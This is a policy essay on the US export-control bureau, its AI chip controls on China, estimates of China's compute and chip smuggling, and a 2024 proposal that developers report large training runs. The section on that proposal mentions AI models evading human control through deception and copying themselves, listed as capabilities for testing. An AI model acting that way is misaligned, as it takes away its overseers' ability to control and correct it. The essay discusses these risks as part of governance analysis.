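# The US export-control bureau as an ally for AI safety goals pursued through computing power

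## The bureau, its powers, and what AI safety advocates want from it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced semiconductors. It writes the rules, decides license applications and employs agents who investigate violations. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. This gives an agency that had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 a large say in who outside the United States can train an advanced AI model.

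That power interests people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some of them want to slow, monitor or cap dangerous development, and BIS already controls exports of the advanced chips that every large AI developer needs. But Congress wrote the bureau's governing law mainly with weapons and foreign militaries in mind, followed closely by the interests of exporters. How much safety advocates can get from BIS depends heavily on that law and on who inside the government can advance or stall a decision.

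### Why chips are a point of control

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can easily copy them once they are published. Compute comes from physical chips, and a chip that one company is using is not available to another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. The paper credits T. Hwang with pointing to the role of compute in 2018, and develops the idea in far more detail. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

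Their case rests on four properties of AI chips. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size of one cluster announced by Amazon's cloud division, draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make them. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia then had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors.

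Developers at the frontier (the highest level of capability then available) also had no obvious way to do without the chips. The compute used for notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computation a dollar buys had doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to the argument. An owner can hide a data center underground, and satellite images of a visible one don't show what it is running. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and small specialized models can also be dangerous. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, perhaps a few dozen for a single copy, so once its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) leak or go public, controlling chips does little to limit its use.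 Controls also give the excluded party a reason to smuggle chips or build its own supply chain. Controlling chips is therefore a good way to influence who can develop a frontier model, but not what people do with it afterwards.

### The bureau's law and mission

BIS carries out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations, which it writes and amends. The act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It opens with a statement of policy, in title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). The statement has more force than most preambles because its last clause lets the government use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed before it.

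Those objectives are fairly specific. The government may restrict an item if it would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security, or if restricting it would significantly further US foreign policy or meet an international obligation. The purposes Congress listed include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, hindering terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving US military superiority, protecting human rights and carrying out international agreements.

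Congress set limits on export controls as well as purposes for them. Officials must consider a control's effect on the US economy before imposing it, and must keep checking whether controls damage US leadership in science and technology, which, according to the act, "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets." Congress also judged that unilateral controls are generally less effective for goods widely available from foreign sources.

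So the statute gives a chip company grounds to complain of lost sales. It has no clause about AI systems escaping human control, so a safety advocate who fears that this might happen has to present the fear as a concern about weapons, infrastructure or foreign policy.

The mission statement on the Commerce Department's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page also combines security and commercial aims. It says BIS advances national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, partly by "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership." In its guiding principles, BIS calls US security its "paramount concern" but also commits to working in partnership with the private sector and to avoiding harm to US industry's competitiveness when there is no appreciable security benefit. This tension is not specific to AI, since balancing security and export competitiveness had concerned Congress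 and the executive branch for decades, as Fergusson and Kerr noted in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

### Foreign-made chips, and how the rules measure a chip

Controls on goods leaving American ports would miss most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls them through a foreign direct product rule. Congress wrote one version into law in 2024, for Iran, and the text, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Statement of policy*, shows how such a rule works. A foreign-made item needs a US license, even if it never enters the United States, when it meets two tests. First, it must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Second, there must be knowledge that the item is bound for Iran or for use in making something bound for Iran.

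BIS's rules for advanced chips work the same way but cover other destinations. Their reach depends on American tools and software being hard to avoid in a modern chip plant, and a plant that used neither would fall outside the rules.

Whether a chip is powerful enough to need a license depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

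The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip handles. Multiplying by it puts chips on one scale, so a chip does not score higher by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Tom's Hardware explained in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* that the count leaves out "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that raises a chip's advertised speed.

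An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 trillion, has a TPP of 20,800 by the figures in 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. BIS originally set the TPP threshold at 4,800. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks officials later wanted to lower it to 1,600 because buyers could combine larger numbers of weaker chips, but that threshold alone would also have covered gaming chips.

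Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100. But the H200 has more and faster memory, and the institute rates it superior at running trained models.

### One license application

Suppose a US company wants to ship H100 servers to a data center operator in a country where the rules require a license. The company applies electronically, describing the goods, the parties and the intended use. According to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, an application for AI chips must also state the combined TPP of all the chips in the shipment. For 20,000 H100s, that is about 316 million.

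BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the regulations, sets out the rest of the process. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks it and either settles it or refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have the authority to review any application. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation. If it fails to do so in time, the rules treat it as having no objection to BIS's decision.

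When the agencies disagree, the application goes first to the Operating Committee, the lowest in a series of committees, which BIS lists among its own offices. The committee's chair decides after hearing the agencies, according to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*. In the higher committees, the members vote.

| Stage | Who acts | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
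| Operating Committee | The chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting agency | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | The head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | The head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

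The steps add up to 90 days, the deadline for the government to resolve an application or send it to the President. A Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in such a post) must sign the first appeal, and a department head must sign each later one, so the Defense Department is unlikely to appeal every decision about servers.

BIS has several ways to delay an application despite the 90-day limit. The clock starts only when BIS registers the application, and if BIS returns a defective application, the next submission counts as new. The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions or accept conditions, while US officials check the buyer abroad, and while the US government seeks assurances from the buyer's government. BIS can also stop the clock to negotiate changes after announcing that it intends to deny the license. If a reviewing agency doesn't respond within 30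 days, it is treated as consenting, but the section that sets the 90-day limit does not provide for approval if BIS misses the deadline.

Commerce also controls much of what the other departments see. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that BIS kept relevant information in several systems to which reviewers had uneven access. Some officials admitted recommending denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, which gives everyone the full file. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. They found out by chance while looking for precedents. BIS acknowledged doing so for five of the licenses, and said the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the transaction. Seven is very few beside the nearly 38,000 applications that BIS processed in 2023,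 and GAO did not establish how common the practice was, but the cases indicate that BIS has the final say over the text of a license.

The applicant can put its case to the Operating Committee in person, but the procedure has no provision for a safety organization or any other outsider to do so. An advocate who wants to stop a sale has to persuade one of the departments to object.

### One Entity List proposal

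The Entity List is the bureau's public list of foreign companies, institutes and people who may receive controlled US goods only under license. Officials can add a party only if they reasonably believe it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

If the Defense Department wants to add a Chinese AI laboratory to the Entity List, it sends a proposal to the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. Adding a party takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses can appeal through the same steps as for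 licenses, up to the President. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* showed the same voting rules in August 2026.

The unanimity rule makes a listing hard to undo. If Commerce wants to relax an entry and Defense does not, the entry stays unless Commerce wins on appeal. Commerce has the advantage on additions, because the 30 days start only when the Commerce chair circulates the proposal. The supplement sets no deadline for that step, or for BIS to draft and publish the change after the vote. The committee can also notify a party individually, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, and a Commerce official signs that too.

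### Four safety aims

Most of BIS's work on AI chips is adversary denial, the effort to keep a technology from named rival states. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) described its task as making sure that US technology is "not enabling foreign adversaries’ advancements" that put US security at risk. BIS cited China's military modernization when it imposed the October 2022 chip controls. A limit for everyone, by contrast, would also bind American developers, on the view that a system's danger doesn't depend on who trains it.

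People who want BIS to serve AI safety have at least four aims, which relate to that divide in different ways. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues offered mechanisms for all of these aims, grouped under visibility, allocation and enforcement, but said they disagreed widely among themselves about which mechanisms, if any, were desirable. They saw existing export controls as an early step that left most of the possibilities unused. IFP's later case against selling Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) to China is narrower and concerns the size of the American lead.

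One aim is to slow frontier development everywhere, so that research on controlling very capable systems has time to catch up. ECRA is nearly useless for this because it governs goods that go abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which in early 2024 held most of the data center capacity outside China that could train large models, can fill their American sites without asking BIS. A ban on sales to China might even speed those companies up. IFP argued that when supply is tight, making Hopper chips for China uses memory and packaging capacity that could go into the newer Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies. IFP made this point to oppose the sales, but it counts against a ban if the goal is to slow all developers down.

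Others want to preserve a lead that could be used for safety. A developer who is well ahead can delay a release to test it without a rival overtaking in the meantime, while one who is barely ahead may not be willing to. This goal fits the statute well, since military superiority and technological leadership are both among its objectives. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the US lead in compute, leaving it with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much as China, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a 4-bit number format. Developers could delay releases for much longer at the top of that range than at the bottom. A bigger gap in the argument is that BIS can help create the lead but has no say in how American companies use it, and nothing in ECRA obliges them to use it for safety.

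Knowing who holds large amounts of compute is a more modest aim, and BIS can pursue about half of it, the part that concerns chips abroad. License applications identify buyers, uses and total TPP, and the bureau can send someone to check that the chips are where the exporter said they would be. A US company that fills a cluster in Texas with chips from a US supplier needs no export license, so licensing produces no record of that cluster. To learn about domestic clusters, the government used Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report the existence, location and computing power of large ones.

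The last aim is to make a domestic rule or an international agreement enforceable. A safety standard for American developers would need another law behind it, because BIS cannot withhold chips that nobody exports. The bureau would have a stronger legal basis for enforcing an international agreement than a limit it devised alone. ECRA expressly covers carrying out US commitments under international agreements, Congress considered multilateral controls the most effective kind, and treaty compliance is already part of the bureau's mission. If the United States and other governments agreed to cap training runs or keep a register of chips, BIS could block chip exports to buyers in countries that broke the terms. This is also the only way the statute could support something like a limit for everyone, but a President would first have to negotiate the agreement, and another agency would have to enforce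 it against American companies.

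## The 2022 chip controls and their effect on China's AI computing

The rule BIS issued on October 7, 2022 restricted finished AI chips as well as the tools, software and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make their own. BIS tightened these controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. By 2026 China had a small fraction of the AI compute available in the United States, yet its best models were only months behind. It is hard to tell how much the controls account for either fact, partly because nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies use.

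### The rule of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS created a new category for high-performance chips and required a license to send them to China. A chip fell into the category only if it met both an arithmetic threshold, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and a threshold for interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, scores about 5,000, just above the arithmetic threshold. BIS would review most license applications with a presumption of denial, but would judge applications case by case if they were for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

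BIS also required licenses for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and extended its controls to more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Americans needed a license to help produce the most advanced chips in China, even if they did not know what the chips were for. Earlier controls on Americans' work had generally applied only to people who knew their work served a forbidden purpose, such as a missile program. BIS argued that this test no longer worked in China because its government was removing the barriers between civilian research and the military.

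BIS's official reasons for the controls were that China was using advanced computing "to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens. The danger it described was AI that did what the Chinese government wanted, and its reasons did not include accidents or loss of human control over AI. Safety advocates also worry about weapons of mass destruction, but BIS had in mind Chinese weapons laboratories running simulations, not a model that helps a terrorist or acts on its own.

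### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two new chips, the A800 and H800. They roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower interconnects, which kept them under one of the two thresholds, so they needed no license. BIS took about a year to restrict them. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in that time.

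BIS dropped the interconnect test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept the threshold of 4,800 and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

Like CSET, the law firm Baker McKenzie saw the change as an answer to buyers who combined many weaker chips. A small chip has a low TPP, but its density is high if its maker uses advanced technology. BIS said that chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily reported. The new thresholds for data center chips worked like this:

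| TPP | Performance density at which the control applied |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | None |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits closely into the third row. ChinaTalk puts its arithmetic performance at about 15 percent of the H200's, which gives a TPP of roughly 2,370. A chip with that TPP needs an area of more than about 740 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2. The largest single die (piece of silicon) that manufacturers can make is around 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. The H20 therefore had to be very large and do little arithmetic for its size.

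Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Their combined computing power equaled that of only about 224,000 H100s, so the revised thresholds did restrict the capacity for training. The thresholds did much less to limit the use of trained models, because they ignored memory speed. Nvidia had given the H20 fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk the chip is arguably better than the H100 at running models for users.

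### Chipmaking tools and memory

The December 2024 revision targeted China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover foreign-made equipment. The stated purpose was again military. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, summarized it as keeping US technology out of Chinese efforts to produce advanced chips with "important military applications."

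BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the same time. In an AI chip, logic does the calculations and memory supplies it with data. HBM stacks memory dies beside the logic so that data can move between them very quickly. South Korean companies dominate its production, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had barely begun making it. Chinese firms again moved faster than BIS. Epoch AI estimates that they had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the control took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

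The controls on chipmaking tools have remained more effective. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. In mass production it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay at about twofold through 2030 because TSMC keeps improving too.

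### How much AI compute China has

Most estimates are in H100 equivalents (H100e). Analysts divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. This method ignores memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 and probably overvalues Huawei's chips.

Epoch AI has published estimates that appear to conflict because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws on public information about more than 500 large systems. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by the company that owns them, and *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer database that uses customs and production records to work out where chips ended up. ChinaTalk counted chips inside China and added those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

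| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 15% (US: 75%) |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute delivered since 2022, by country | About 10% (US: 72%) |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus remote access | About 14% |

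ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100e out of 20 million worldwide, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese manufacturers supplied about 904,000, legal imports about 460,000, and smuggling another 452,000. The largest part, just over a million, was in foreign data centers, where Chinese companies rented chips and used them remotely. US rules mostly allowed this until November 2026. If these figures are about right, half of China's AI compute came from smuggling, which BIS had failed to stop, and rental, which it had not tried to restrict.

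Nick Corvino checked the total in ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors did not share their numbers beforehand, but Corvino called his method less precise and said both of them might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Remote access is the least certain part of the count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and the upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese compute. The Institute for Progress put remote access at nearly a quarter of China's supply, and the consultancy Hutong Research put it at about 30 percent. Cloud companies know what they rent and to whom, but do not publish it. This is a poor result for anyone who hoped chip controls would reveal who has large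 amounts of compute. BIS licensed chip shipments for four years without producing a public count of the users, and ChinaTalk's main recommendation was that the government start collecting one.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They drew on press investigations of the Chinese market and multiplied a likely number of sellers by a likely volume per seller.

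A year later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined that method with a second one, based on allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains. It discounted the allegations for errors and scaled them up for undetected cases. The second method gave a median of 530,000 H100e through the end of 2025, compared with 700,000 from the market side. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute inside China, and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

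Much of this range reflects a guess about how much diversion has been detected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent had been, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, and nearly 90 percent of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The published estimates are also not independent, since both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on the CNAS model.

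Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling on this scale made the controls much weaker than they looked on paper, but they still had an effect, because even 1.6 million H100e would be only about 8 percent of the world total.

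### Huawei's output

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is close to this, and it expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s that year, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent at the extremes of the uncertainty that most favor Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using assumptions that favor Huawei, put its share at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

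Epoch AI reached its figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 of the 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on the remaining stockpile and on HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000. Much of the logic was also foreign. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found dies from TSMC. The growth in Huawei's output therefore overstates what Chinese factories could do alone. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

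These figures are the best evidence that the controls on tools and memory work, but they may not work forever. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, more than ten times its 2026 output. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but many Chinese developers could train a dangerous model with that volume of chips, which may matter more to a safety advocate than the size of Nvidia's lead.

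Compute is also useful only if someone can assemble enough of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

### The gap between models

Chinese models lag by much less than these ratios might suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, though only on cyber tasks. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, a December article in the Hindustan Times, put the general lag at around six months.

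None of these numbers measures the effect of the controls. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and companies in both countries release both kinds. The UK institute looked at only two Chinese models and one field of skill. More importantly, nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would have been if they had been free to buy any chip they could afford.

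Even without the controls, Chinese AI firms could have afforded fewer chips than their American rivals, so the controls don't account for the whole compute gap. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other factors make the lag in Chinese models smaller than a compute shortage alone would produce. OpenAI and Anthropic say that some Chinese developers use distillation without permission, training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has denied that its gains came from this. Chinese labs also trained on stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, so the performance of their models reflects the controls as they worked in practice, loopholes included.

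Measuring the lag in months also misses some effects of compute. A lab with few chips may still produce one very good model by concentrating everything on it, and then be unable to run as many copies or try as many new ideas as a rival with more chips. But the gap does limit how much the controls can have helped a safety advocate who wants an American lead. Even if the controls caused the whole gap, four to seven months is not long to hold back a model for testing before a competitor catches up.

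### DeepSeek and the objection that controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build what it had previously bought. "They are forcing China to build an alternative stack," Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company stands to gain from sales to China, has long made the same argument. A related claim is that Chinese engineers learned to train good models with less compute because chips were scarce.

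In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became the main evidence cited for both claims. It released models that rivaled leading American ones and said it had used far fewer chips. Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* reported the view that US restrictions had sped up the search for ways to use fewer chips. But DeepSeek said it had trained its latest model on H800s, which it could have bought legally during the year BIS took to ban them. It had also acquired at least 10,000 A100s by 2021. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the research organization RAND, argued that an earlier ban on the H800 would have made the model harder to produce. DeepSeek's success in 2025 is therefore better evidence that enforcement was slow than that the controls failed once in force.

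DeepSeek's methods were efficient, but it published them, so American companies can use them on many more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a developer with little compute catch up with last year's models, but does not necessarily help it overtake anyone.

DeepSeek's later attempts to use Chinese chips are a more direct test. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that the company, encouraged by officials, tried to train its next model on Huawei hardware, failed, and postponed the release. Huawei had sent its own engineers to help. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that DeepSeek then switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it had adapted the model to run on Huawei chips, but two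 industry sources told The Business Times that it had still trained the model on Nvidia's.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 16,000 Huawei chips by mid-2026. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that these could plausibly serve its users and do much of the later refinement of its models. Both tasks mostly involve running a trained model, which depends heavily on memory. Initial training depends more on arithmetic and on constant communication among thousands of chips. Cunningham found that Nvidia's advantage was much larger for this work, at eight to ten times per chip.

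The strongest case for the critics comes from a different company. Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced in 2026 that it had trained a large model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The standard estimate of training compute is:

6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters (the model's weights) at a time and learned from 35 trillion tokens (fragments of text), so training it took roughly 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimated that the chips could do this in about 33 days and judged Meituan's account feasible, though nobody has verified it independently. Outside tests placed LongCat well below the leading models, but it is very large, and Meituan appears to have built it without American chips.

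Lacking the restricted chips mostly slows AI development in China. Cunningham estimated that training a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the total compute, because developers also have to test designs and train smaller versions. A lab that waits ten times as long for the result of each experiment will try fewer ideas.

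Chinese developers describe the shortage in similar terms. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent at best. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president told investors that the loss "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that the company's major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months if it lost all its overseas compute. Executives have reason to blame Washington for delays, but they also have reason to reassure investors, and these statements did the opposite.

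IFP answers the claim about China's chip industry by arguing that Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, because the controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips China can make. It also argues that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did. This second point is supported by what happened after Washington approved sales of the H200, when China in effect blocked its import to push companies toward local products. The critics are probably right that the controls brought Huawei more customers and more engineers willing to work on its software. That help will matter more as Chinese memory production grows.

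*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in the Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said in November 2026 that DeepSeek was again trying to use Huawei's chips, this time to train its next flagship model, V5. If V5 comes close to the best American models, and Huawei's chips did most of the training, the argument that China still needs Nvidia at the frontier will be much weaker.

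## The 2024 proposal to make US developers report large training runs

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have applied directly to American AI companies, whose work at home the chip controls did not limit. Anyone planning a very large training run in the United States would have had to tell the government in advance and answer questions about safety tests and security. The rule would not have given BIS power to stop a run, and BIS never finalized it. Still, the proposal was unusually close to what safety advocates want, because it covered American developers and treated loss of human control as a risk.

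### The order and the Defense Production Act

The proposal carried out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Its Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and what protected those weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

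BIS later defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Export control law doesn't mention evading human control, and BIS didn't include it in its reasons for the 2022 chip controls. The order also asked for tests of whether a model could copy itself.

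ECRA governs exports, so it could not support a requirement that US developers report training runs. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. One section lets the government demand information from companies, and BIS had long used it to survey industries that the military depends on. Those surveys mostly cover employment, supply chains, finances and production.

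On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The government did therefore collect some of this information, but the act forbids publishing the answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so outsiders cannot judge what BIS learned.

### What the rule would have required

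BIS had to issue a survey before anyone owed it an answer. The main change in the proposal, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explained, was to make reporting automatic. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned in the next six months. The text in the Federal Register (2024) kept the order's threshold for training runs but changed the definition of a cluster:

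| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Run using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
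| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |

After a company gave notice, BIS would send it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have to cover its training activities and how it secured them, who owned and held the model weights and how those parties protected them, and the results of red-team tests, along with any fixes the company had made. They would also have to cover other information about safety, reliability or national security risks, which would let BIS ask about almost anything relevant. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. After reporting an activity, it would have to file for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

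BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) listed penalties of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for failing to comply. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford such a run, so any deterrence would have come from the threat of prison and bad publicity.

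### A run that crosses the threshold

The compute used in a training run can be worked out from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. They reach 10²⁶ operations after about 5 million seconds, or 59 days. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take 146 days.

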